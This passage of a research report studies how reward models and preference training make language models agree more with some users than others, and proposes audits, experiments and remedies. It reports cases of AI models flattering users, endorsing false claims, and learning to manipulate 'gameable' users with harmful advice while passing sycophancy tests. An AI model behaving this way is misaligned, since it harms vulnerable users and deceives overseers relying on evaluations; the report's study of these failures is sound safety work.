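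Some of this consistency may come from the metric. A reward model that gave every option the same score would align best with groups whose answers are spread most evenly across the options. With four ordered options, its alignment would be 0.93 with a group that splits 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, but only 0.65 with a group that splits 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. Reward models with weak opinions would therefore rank groups in much the same order, whatever those opinions were. Groups with more extreme politics did rank low, which fits this explanation. An analyst could test it by adding a hypothetical model that scores all options equally to the comparison.

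A reward model can lean strongly towards one group's opinions without favouring agreement with that group's members. Suppose it scores "yes" one point higher than "no" on some question, whoever is asking. The tilt is then +1 for users who say the answer is yes and −1 for users who say it is no, whichever group they belong to.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models by placing a description of a person from a particular group before the question. The description was either a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about identity with its answer. None of the three reliably brought the scores closer to the group's real opinions. The effect sizes were between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the group better without the description.

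A reward model could in principle create a gap by guessing a user's beliefs from a description and rewarding answers that match them. Elle's result is some evidence against this, at least for these models. But Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and the descriptions indicated whose opinions to express, not who had made a claim.

### Dialect in the prompt and in the answer

A user's dialect can reveal their identity without any description of them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They removed the programming questions from RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, leaving 1,843 examples. They translated the text into AAL with two sets of rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

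The first experiment translated the prompt and both answers together. All 17 reward models then picked the better answer less often, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it favoured an answer that gave out the PIN.

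The second compared the scores of the same text in the two dialects. Every model scored the mainstream English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly from Twitter, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were not chatbot answers, and the researchers had to score them without a prompt.

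The third experiment kept the prompt fixed and changed only the dialect of the answer. After an AAL prompt, all 17 models scored the AAL answer lower than the mainstream one, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. After a mainstream prompt, the difference was 0.39 to 0.96. Training on these scores would push a model towards mainstream English even with users who write in AAL. The preference for mainstream answers was slightly weaker after AAL prompts in 13 of the 17 models, so the user's dialect had some influence, but much less than the answer's dialect.

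Part of the penalty may be for unnatural text rather than AAL itself. In an earlier test, AAL speakers rated the spelling changes 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The mixed results on human-written text fit this explanation.

An audit of the tilt has to change the dialect of the prompt while keeping both answers the same, and none of the three experiments did this. The lower accuracy in the first experiment might come from the prompt, the answers or both. An auditor should keep every answer in one dialect and translate only the user's message, preferably using a translator who speaks the dialect.

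### When only the user changes

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* contains the closest existing test. The researchers generated 16 answers to each version of a prompt, kept those with no racial or gendered words to swap, and scored each under both versions. Skywork's reward model scored the same answer about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white person instead of a Black person, and higher by about the same amount when it described a man instead of a woman.

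This average bonus cancels out in training, but the bonus varied between answers. Answers written for the white version gained 0.33 points when the prompt described a white person, while answers written for the Black version gained 0.15. Half the difference, 0.09 points, is the bonus an answer gets when it is scored under the prompt it was written for. For gender, that bonus was 0.15 points. Training can act on this matching bonus because it favours some answers to a prompt over others. The experiment did not separate agreeing answers from correcting ones, so it cannot show whether the tilt changed.

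*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* shows why an audit needs a placebo cue as well as a neutral one. The researchers scored one fixed answer to each of 127 questions, with no user profile and with each of six psychological profiles. A profile of a distressed user lowered Skywork's scores by 1.12 standard deviations, and a profile of a driven, assertive user lowered them by 1.02. For a DeBERTa model, the drops were 1.08 and 1.11. Most of the effect in these two models came from having any profile at all. ArmoRM's scores rose instead, by 0.76 for the distressed user and 0.31 for the driven one. Because the researchers scored only one answer per question, their data cannot show whether a profile changes a model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing answers.

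The position of the description matters too. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put statements such as "I am a woman" at the start of the answers instead of in the user's message. A reward model trained on votes from a legal advice forum favoured the answer with "I am a woman" over the same answer with "I am a man" 90% of the time. It also favoured answers with a statement over the same answers without one, 99% of the time for "I am a woman" and 93% for "I am a man". In this position the statement describes whoever wrote the answer, so the result is weak evidence of how reward models respond to users.

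### The audit step by step

1. Choose at least 200 false or unsupported claims, labelled for validity in advance, and a separate set of true ones. Include claims that fit neither group's stereotype, and favour claims with which the starting policy sometimes agrees.

2. Write about ten agreeing and ten correcting answers to each claim, using a message with no description of the user. Take them from the starting policy where possible, because training will act on the answers that policy produces. Match the two kinds of answer for length, warmth and confidence. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that reward models were more sensitive to changes in an answer's style than to controlled changes in the prompt, so a careless mismatch could outweigh the effect of the cue.

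3. Attach the same kinds of cue as in a test of a finished model: the two descriptions under comparison, a neutral version and a placebo. Use several wordings for each group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) analysed 14.8 million prompts asking for advice and found that different signals of the same identity had only partly overlapping effects.

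4. Score every answer under every cue, in the format that the reward model uses during training.

5. For each claim i and cue g, calculate the reward tilt T(i, g). Then average the difference between the two cues over all n claims:

   D(g, h) = (1/n) Σᵢ [T(i, g) − T(i, h)]

6. Estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping over claims. Draw n claims at random with replacement, keep each claim's answers and cues together, and recalculate D. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. Resampling individual answers would make the interval too narrow, because it would treat 20 answers about flu as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

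7. Repeat the audit on other reward models. If they all show the same difference, an odd feature of the claims or answers may be responsible. If only one does, look at how that model was trained.

8. Confirm the result with best-of-N selection, as Shapira and colleagues did for users in general.

The scores below are invented. They are averages over 200 false claims, such as the claim that antibiotics cure flu.

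| User description | Agreeing answers | Correcting answers | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Placebo: recently moved house | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Retired farmer, 68 | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Graphic designer, 30 | 1.9 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

The tilt is −0.2 for the farmer and −0.5 for the designer, so D is 0.3 and the reward model scores agreement more favourably for the farmer. The agreeing answers alone would suggest the opposite, because they score 0.7 points higher for the designer than for the farmer, but the correcting answers score 1 point higher for the designer. The placebo has the same tilt as the designer, which suggests that the farmer's description raises the score of agreement relative to correction, rather than that the designer's description lowers it.

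Training can produce a gap in agreement between the two users even when the reward model favours correction for both. Suppose the starting policy agrees with each user 30% of the time, β = 2, and all answers of the same kind have the same score. Training would lower agreement to 22.3% for the farmer and 13.6% for the designer, a gap of 8.7 percentage points. A developer who checked only whether the reward model favours correction would approve the model despite this gap.

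If the difference in tilt had a standard deviation of one point across claims, 200 claims would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.44 for D. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 with 80% power would take about 780 claims. Adding answers per claim helps less than adding claims, because both cues are paired with the same answers, so much of the variation between answers already cancels out.

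The average tilt is a safe guide only under weak optimisation pressure, so the audit ends with best-of-N selection. The auditor draws a set of answers without any cue, has the reward model pick the best answer under each cue, and compares how often the winners agree with the user. With N = 2, the chosen answer agrees if both answers agree, or if only one does and it scores higher:

P(chosen answer agrees) = p² + 2p(1 − p)w

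Here p is the starting rate of agreement and w is the chance that an answer agreeing with the user outscores one correcting them. If p is 30%, and w is 45% for the farmer and 38% for the designer, the winning answers agree with the farmer 27.9% of the time and with the designer 25.0% of the time. The gap may be larger at higher N, so the auditor should also try values such as 4, 16 and 64.

Both cues use the same answers, so any gap in this test comes from the reward model. A second run should draw new answers under each cue to also capture differences in what the policy writes for each user, including the tailored answers that earned a bonus from Skywork's model. That run is closer to what would happen in training.

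### Problems with cues and scores

A cue can make some answers read strangely. Advice to rest before going back to the office makes sense for the designer but not for a retired farmer. If such advice appears mainly in the correcting answers, the reward model will score those answers lower for the farmer, and the tilt will appear to favour agreement. The simplest remedy is to write answers that don't mention the user's life. The auditor can also ask people who don't know the purpose of the test how well each answer fits each description, then recalculate D without the answers that fit badly.

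Style can cause a similar error. Subtracting one tilt from another removes a bonus for warmth only if the bonus is the same for both users. If a reward model scores warmth higher for older users, and the agreeing answers are warmer, the tilt will rise for those users even if agreement itself gets no extra reward. To separate the effect of warmth from that of agreement, the auditor can write a warm and a plain version of each agreeing and correcting answer and calculate D for each style.

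Because scores have no common scale across prompts, the auditor should always calculate the tilt under each cue before comparing cues.

A cue might also shrink or stretch the differences between scores, which affects some training methods more than others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, subtracts the average score for each prompt and divides by the standard deviation. If a cue halved every difference between answers, the raw tilt would halve but the signal used in GRPO would barely change. A developer who uses GRPO should therefore also calculate the tilt in standard deviations for each prompt. This also makes it easier to compare reward models whose scores cover different ranges.

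### When there is no separate reward model

For a model trained by DPO, the auditor can use the implied score. The tilt is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over agreeing answers, minus the same average over correcting answers. The auditor can leave out the factor 1/β when comparing cues, because it multiplies every tilt by the same amount. Mire and colleagues used this log ratio to score the DPO models in their study. The method requires probabilities from both versions of the model, so outsiders usually cannot apply it to a commercial system and can only test the finished model's behaviour.

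The auditor can show an AI judge the user's message, an agreeing answer and a correcting answer, and ask which answer is better. The judge should get the same instructions and rubric as in training, and see each pair in both orders in case it favours whichever answer comes first. The log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer then replace the tilt. If the judge chose it in 46% of comparisons for the farmer and 38% for the designer, the log-odds would be −0.16 and −0.49, a difference of 0.33. A judge that always gives the same verdict on a claim produces infinite log-odds, so the auditor should pool the claims in a logistic regression instead of calculating log-odds for each one. If the judge grades answers separately, the difference in average grades can serve as the tilt.

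A difference in tilt between users could still come from stereotypes learned in pretraining rather than from the raters. A developer can separate the two explanations by training several reward models from the same starting point on different raters' choices, then running the same audit on each.

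## Experiments that change the raters and retrain the model

An audit can show that a reward model favours agreement with some users, but not that the raters caused this. To show that, a developer has to change who does the rating, keep everything else the same, and retrain the model. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes random allocation of prompts and answers across a representative population as the gold standard for learning preferences.

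Researchers have retrained models on one group's ratings, on feedback from simulated users, and on scores from AI judges with different instructions. None of these experiments tested whether changing the hired raters changes the accommodation gap.

### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues, whose survey found small differences between groups of raters, also trained models on one group's ratings at a time. They compared models trained on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters, with the same number of ratings from each group in a pair. The seven models, training method and AI scorer were the same as in their comparison of aggregation rules.

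Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White raters' than with Black raters'. All three differences were statistically significant. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.24 and raised emotional awareness by about 0.08, so by comparison the choice of group made a small difference to toxicity but a fairly large one to emotional awareness.

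Conservative and Black raters gave the answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This may be because lenient raters mark fewer answers as bad, so training has less to correct. That would also explain why models trained on men's ratings were slightly more toxic, since men saw less toxicity in the answers. If so, the differences between the models reflect how strictly each group rated more than which answers it preferred.

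The researchers found no significant spill-over. Whether women or men rated toxicity made no clear difference to emotional awareness, and which group rated emotional awareness made no clear difference to toxicity. But a small spill-over would have been hard to detect. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, so the two qualities are linked. If women's ratings changed toxicity by a seventh of the full effect, a proportional change in emotional awareness would be only about 0.01.

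This is good evidence that the make-up of a rater pool can affect a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the groups, because all seven models were trained on the same few sets of ratings. Similar results across the models show that the effect does not depend on one model, but another sample of women and men might have produced a different result. Ali and colleagues also did not compare how the models behaved towards different users. A model trained on liberals' ratings could be more emotionally aware with everyone and have no accommodation gap.

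### Learning which users to please

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest demonstration that training can make a model treat users differently. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B as a therapy chatbot for simulated users with problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. Another copy of Llama played each user and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10.

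The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs only single answers marked good or bad. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Notes with each conversation described gameable users as easily convinced by the therapist and the others as independent.

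Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still advising everyone else appropriately. Its scores on two standard sycophancy tests were no different from before training, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

In further experiments, half the users were gameable, and the researchers varied the clues that identified them. In one, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the gameable users faster than it had from descriptions of their character, perhaps because calling someone gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart as the conversation went on. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

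The colour experiment is especially relevant to the accommodation gap. A person's favourite colour is no evidence about whether they should gamble, but training can evidently tie a model's behaviour to such an irrelevant cue if the cue predicts what will be rewarded.

But the feedback came from the users themselves, as in author-coupled labelling, not from independent hired raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. The exception is when annotators hold the conversations themselves. The experiment did not test whether independent raters would reward agreement more for some users than for others.

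The simulated users were also deliberately easy to exploit, and the model harmed them by giving bad advice rather than by agreeing with false claims. The researchers argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of real people give feedback like the simulated users did. That argument is reasonable for a company that trains on clicks, but the experiment can't show how large the effect would be with real users.

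### When the model can't see what users want

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, varied the mix of simulated users and kept the rest of the training fixed. They used a system that trains empathetic chatbots with the user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some of its users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They set the share of these validation-seekers at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%, and trained Qwen2.5 7B without telling it what any user wanted.

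They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The starting model sided with 34% of the posters whom readers had judged at fault. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3.1 points according to one AI judge and 4.4 according to another.

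Zhang and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory to work out what had changed:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of blameless posters the model sided with, and F is the share of at-fault posters it sided with. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. d′ measures how well the model separates the two kinds of poster, and a lower c means that it sides with people more readily. The starting model had an H of 61% and an F of 34%, which gives a d′ of 0.69 and a c of 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from none to half lowered c by about 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Those changes correspond to siding with about 79% of blameless posters and 50% of those at fault, so the model still distinguished between the two groups but sided with both more readily.

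Models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers sided more often with at-fault posters, even those who asked to be told directly if they were wrong. Across these models, the increase was 11 points for posters who made that request and 13 points for those who made no request.

When the model could instead see each user's goal during training, it sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. With other at-fault users, it became stricter than the starting model. This matches the toy model, in which treatment can differ between users only if the cue is visible.

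However, a stated wish for validation is a stronger cue than age or occupation, because it is also a request the model may simply be following. When the researchers replaced the stated goal with an arbitrary tag for each type of user, the model did not target validation-seekers. That seems to conflict with the favourite-colour result, but they tried the tag in only one run, which also differed from the others in how the model earned reward. It is still unclear whether a model would learn to use an ordinary demographic cue in this setting.

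Less evidence comes from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a live test of three chatbot versions that gave different weights to the predicted chance of a "Love" reaction. Each version received at least a million prompts. Greater weight brought more of these reactions, but the most heavily optimised version also began ending conversations unnecessarily. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) concludes that models of users' thumbs-up clicks were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often clicked at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, and the reward models could score the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. Both papers concern optimising for users' clicks, and neither varied which users were clicking.

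### Changing an AI judge's instructions

Any description of the rater pool should include an AI judge's instructions, because changing them can change which answers win. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training the same model against judges with different rubrics.

The researchers started with 3,602 values found in real conversations with AI systems and selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising the value and one emphasising its opposite. The instructions to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics encouraged it. The one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

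The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B against each rubric, using GRPO and the same 30,823 prompts. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained to the opposite values, which is the 2.95-point gap mentioned earlier. For supportiveness alone, the gap was 5.98 points.

All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, which would be very unlikely if the rubrics had no effect. The gap also kept growing, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. However, a model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%, so emphasising the values added only about two points over ordinary instructions. The remaining point of the gap came from the opposite rubrics, many of which explicitly rewarded correction.

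Twenty randomly chosen values gave mixed results. Emphasising self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising clinical precision or realistic expectations reduced it.

The researchers did not test whether any rubric made the model agree more with some users than with others. Two of their rubrics would be good candidates for such a test because they could lead the judge to reward different answers for different people. Under the rubric for respect for expertise, the judge must treat the user as knowledgeable and defer to claims in the user's field. Under the rubric for context-awareness, the judge must reward answers that fit the user's "evident worldview". Context-awareness was a randomly chosen value, and it also increased inappropriate agreement.

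Written instructions do not fully determine what an AI judge rewards. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared answers under a constitution that explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. An experiment on AI judges should therefore vary the judge model and its instructions separately.

### A design that could settle the question

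The missing experiment would change the mix of hired raters, who judges whose prompts, and how votes are combined, then test the trained models on different users. One round of data collection could supply every version:

1. Use a survey to find two groups, M and N, that tend to hold different false beliefs.
2. Collect equal numbers of prompts from the two groups. Each prompt should contain a false claim that its author believes and a cue to the author's group. Prepare the same agreeing and correcting answers for every version of the experiment.
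3. Have the author judge the answers, along with two other people who made the same claim. Have three M raters and three N raters, none of whom wrote the prompt, judge them as well.
4. Build training sets from these judgments. Make the pool 80% M, half M or 20% M; use author-coupled or independent labelling; and keep either one vote or the majority of three.
5. Train a reward model and a policy on each set, with the same starting model, number of comparisons and optimisation pressure.
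6. Test each policy on new false claims with matched user cues, and compare the log-odds of agreement before and after training.

With independent labelling, the developer can change the raters while keeping the prompts half M and half N. If the rater pool is 80% M under author-coupled labelling, M users also wrote 80% of the prompts. The developer can create that mix by using more of the M users' prompts, but should also run an independent-labelling version with the same prompts for comparison.

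Each training set also needs several training runs, because chance can have a large effect on the results. In two of Zhang and colleagues' runs with 24.6% validation-seekers, the rate at which the model sided with at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose by 13.4 and 6.4 points. With 50% validation-seekers, it rose by 10.6 and 20.9 points. Someone who had done only the first run at each level would have concluded that more validation-seekers made the model less sycophantic.

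Those runs suggest a standard deviation of about six points between runs with the same settings. If the accommodation gap varied as much, detecting a ten-point difference between two pools would take about seven runs for each pool, and a five-point difference would take about 24. The 20% M pool is useful because if a skewed pool creates a five-point gap, reversing the skew should reverse the gap, so the two skewed pools would differ by ten points. Each run should also draw a new sample of raters. Otherwise the repeated runs would show how much training varies, but not whether other people from the same groups would give similar results.

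The full design has 12 combinations with seven training runs each, for a total of 84 runs. A developer could begin with 14 runs that use independent labelling and single votes, seven with the 80% M pool and seven with the 20% M pool. If the gap reverses between the two pools, the developer can use the remaining runs to test how labelling and vote-counting change it.

### What each explanation predicts

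Under the toy model's assumptions, with β = 2 and a starting rate of 30% for both groups, the experiment would give the following rates of agreement with false claims.

| Who judges | Votes used | Pool 80% M (M, N users) | Pool half M (M, N users) | Pool 20% M (M, N users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent raters | One | 57.5%, 23.7% | 39%, 39% | 23.7%, 57.5% |
| Independent raters | Majority of three | 70.9%, 20.9% | 44%, 44% | 20.9%, 70.9% |
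| People who made the claim | One | 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% |
| People who made the claim | Majority of three | 85%, 85% | 85%, 85% | 85%, 85% |

Real effects would probably be much smaller, so the pattern matters more than the size. If the gap arises because raters favour answers they agree with and the pool is skewed, reversing the pool's skew should reverse the gap under independent labelling, and author-coupled labelling should raise agreement for everyone.

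If stereotypes from pretraining are responsible, changing the pool of raters should make little difference. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every model that had only been pretrained already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. Dropping an answer because the user objected was rare before later training, but it appeared in every model afterward. The final test should therefore include both claims made at the start and objections made after the model has answered, since raters may affect only how models respond to objections.

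The starting model can also influence the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama and Gemma inherited different leanings from those models. More preference data reduced the difference, but one pair still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Experiments should therefore use the same starting model for every pool of raters, then repeat the main comparison with a second starting model. If the gap changes with the starting model but not with the raters, pretraining is the better explanation.

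The developer could test for sparse data by adding a version that discards most of the N users' prompts but keeps the same raters. If raters reward agreement with all users equally, every version should show a similar rise in log-odds for both kinds of user.

If the gap does not change with the pool, its confidence interval shows how large an effect the experiment could have missed. An interval from −3 to +3 points would be reassuring, while one from −15 to +15 would settle very little. The earlier stages can help explain the result:

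- If M and N raters chose agreeing answers equally often for each kind of user, the two groups did not differ in the way the theory requires.
- If their choices differed but the reward tilt was the same under both user cues, the reward model may have judged each claim separately instead of linking agreement to the user.
- If the tilt differed but the policy's behaviour did not, optimisation pressure may have been too weak, or the starting policy may have agreed too rarely for training to have much effect.

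A null result would apply most directly to the groups, claims and starting models tested. It would be weak evidence about models that a company trains on users' clicks.

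## Ways to reduce unequal agreement

A developer who finds an accommodation gap can try to reduce it while collecting ratings, preparing the training data, or computing the reward, or when the finished model answers a user. Researchers have tested several remedies for sycophancy in general, but no known study has tested one on the accommodation gap. The figures for M and N users below therefore come from the toy model. In that model, ordinary training with the skewed pool and β = 2 brings agreement with false claims to 57.5% for M users and 23.7% for N users.

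### Collecting the ratings

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that representative rater pools may better capture preferences against inappropriate validation. In the toy model, a balanced pool closes the gap because M and N raters hold different beliefs, so recruiting raters only by age or gender may not help.

If Shapira and colleagues are right about author-coupled labelling, having someone other than the author judge each prompt should lower agreement overall. But it can also create a gap between groups of users, because in the toy model the skewed rater pool lowers agreement much more for N users than for M users. A developer who switches to independent labelling should therefore balance the rater pool at the same time.

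Raters could also look up the disputed claim. If they prefer the agreeing answer because they share the user's mistake, a link to a reliable source should weaken that preference. Suppose the link lowers the rate at which these raters choose the agreeing answer from 70% to 45%, while the others stay at 40%. Even with the skewed pool, agreement would fall to 20.9% for M users and 17.1% for N users, reducing both the gap and the overall level without recruiting new raters. Each comparison would take longer, though, and the link will do little if raters distrust the source, or if the claim is contested or concerns the user's private life.

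Developers could also change the instructions they give raters. Asking raters to judge as if they had written the request, as HH-RLHF did, may encourage them to take the user's side. Developers could instead ask raters first which answers are accurate, then which of the accurate ones they prefer. The effect may be modest, since in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with AI judges, rubrics that rewarded correction lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one percentage point.

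### Preparing the data

If new ratings are too expensive, the developer can give the two groups of raters equal weight in the existing data, but this makes the estimates noisier.

The developer should also balance examples in which the user is right with examples in which the user is wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), following an experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, describes a model trained without this balance. The training data consisted of arithmetic problems in which the user gave the correct answer and the model confirmed it, and the model learned to confirm users' wrong answers as well.

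This balance has to hold within each kind of user. Suppose M users are right in 80% of their prompts and N users in 40%. Perfect raters would choose the agreeing answer at those same rates. A reward model that can't tell which claims are true could then learn to favour agreement with M users in general, even though no rater made a mistake. Weighting true and false claims equally for each kind of user removes this link between user type and agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a similar audit and reweighting by validity, but have not tested it.

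Removing bad examples can fail when no particular example is to blame. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, an openly documented model. For about half of its preference pairs, the developers had simply labelled an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. DPO increased how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer under pressure, from 12% to 32%.

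Yet the data did not appear to reward agreement. In pairs where exactly one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer won only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help. The important factor was the difference between the two models that wrote the answers, since the large one gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time when trained on these pairs with their original labels, but only 0.6% of the time when the researchers swapped the winners and losers.

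Blank and colleagues recommend taking winning and losing answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. They trained models of only 7 to 8 billion parameters and did not compare kinds of user. But this dataset would have passed a check of mixed pairs, so a developer should also test for an accommodation gap in the models that write the answers.

Another option is to train the model to give the same answer whatever the user believes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs a plain question with a version in which the user prefers a wrong answer, and uses the model's own answer to the plain question as the training target for both. To reduce the accommodation gap, a developer could pair a claim without a user cue with the same claim under each cue. This would make answers more equal but not necessarily more correct. If the model already accepts a false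 claim without a cue, training would teach it to accept that claim from everyone.

### Changing the reward

A developer can also subtract a penalty, λ, from the score of every answer that agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement (Theorem 6). As before, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is its average over correcting answers.

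1. Without a penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.
2. Subtracting λ from the agreeing answers' scores multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ).
3. Agreement stays at its starting rate if exp(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀.

Solving for λ gives:

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}

If training would lower agreement anyway, the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, the one trained with this penalty is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty reduces the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor relative to the correcting ones, so it doesn't affect what the model learned about choosing between two corrections, such as preferring the clearer one.

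In the toy model, all answers of the same kind have the same score, so the penalty equals the reward tilt whenever the tilt is positive. The penalty is 0.575 for M users and zero for N users.

| Change to training | Agreement with M users | Agreement with N users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 23.7% | 34 points |
| Smallest penalty for each prompt: 0.575 for M users, none for N users | 30% | 23.7% | 6.3 points |
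| One penalty of 0.263 for everyone | 44.5% | 15.5% | 29 points |
| Equal group weights, then a penalty of 0.201 for everyone | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.736 for M users only | 23.7% | 23.7% | 0 |

The smallest penalty leaves a gap of 6.3 points because the rule prevents increases but does not require equality. For the same reason, it would leave intact a gap that existed before preference training.

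Calculating a penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the results may not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. In the toy model, with equal numbers of M and N prompts, the single penalty lowers the average to 30% but hardly narrows the gap. It reduces the log-odds of agreement by the same amount for both kinds of user, so the difference in log-odds doesn't change.

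Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but an earlier experiment supports the general idea. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used the result to select the best of up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. Under the original reward, stronger selection made the comments depend more on whether the user liked the poem. The penalty reversed this effect. The models are now old, and flattering someone about a poem is different from endorsing a false claim.

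Any such penalty depends on a reliable agreement detector. Suppose two groups of users both have the tilt of 0.575 and the matching penalty, but the detector catches 90% of agreeing answers for one group and 70% for the other, perhaps because it handles the second group's dialect badly. After training, the model would agree with the first group 34.3% of the time and the second 41.4%, a seven-point gap caused by the detector alone. Training would also favour the agreeing answers that the detector misses, so their share of all agreeing answers would rise from 10% to 26% for the first group. The developer should therefore compare the detector's errors across user cues and measure the final result with a different grader.

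The penalty also requires knowing which claims are false, since penalising all agreement would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. The method in *Pressure, What Pressure?* avoids this requirement by penalising the model when its answer differs from the one it gave to the same question and evidence without the user's assertion of authority. A separate reward keeps the model responsive to evidence. The method reduced sycophancy in five models, by up to 17 points on a test in which users suggest a wrong answer. Without safeguards, though, training drifted towards short, evasive answers. A developer could target the accommodation gap by penalising differences from the model's answer to the same claim without a user cue.

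Penalties on individual answers can do little when the answers being scored show no visible agreement, as with OLMo 3. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that such penalties and data filtering reduced OLMo 3's sycophancy only by giving up the benefits of DPO, much as a lower learning rate would. Another penalty worked better. It limited how much the model relied on an internal direction associated with sycophancy to distinguish winning answers from losing ones. This kept sycophancy near its level before DPO while preserving the gains on six benchmarks, and also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

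The main risk is that training against a detector can make the detector less accurate. After training, the chance that the original detector would score a sycophantic example above a non-sycophantic one fell from 98.1% to 93.1%, although a newly trained probe still separated the two kinds perfectly. Fel and colleagues did not compare kinds of user, but a developer could in principle penalise a reward model's reliance on the user's identity in the same way.

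### When the model answers

A user profile that matches the claim can raise inappropriate agreement by several points, so one obvious step is to leave profiles out when the question is factual. Telling the model to ignore who the user is would be easier, but the evidence that this works is poor. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave 60 disputes to Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1. Each prompt contained both people's full accounts, and the researchers changed which account was the user's.

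Labelling a position as the user's raised the log-odds that the model would support it by 16.10 for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. For GPT-4.1, that multiplies the odds by about 11,000. This bias stayed above 11 for Qwen under every instruction tested. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the user's identity, or to imagine not knowing it, reduced its bias to between 2.5 and 6.6. Telling it not to be sycophantic overcorrected, producing a bias of 5.94 against the user.

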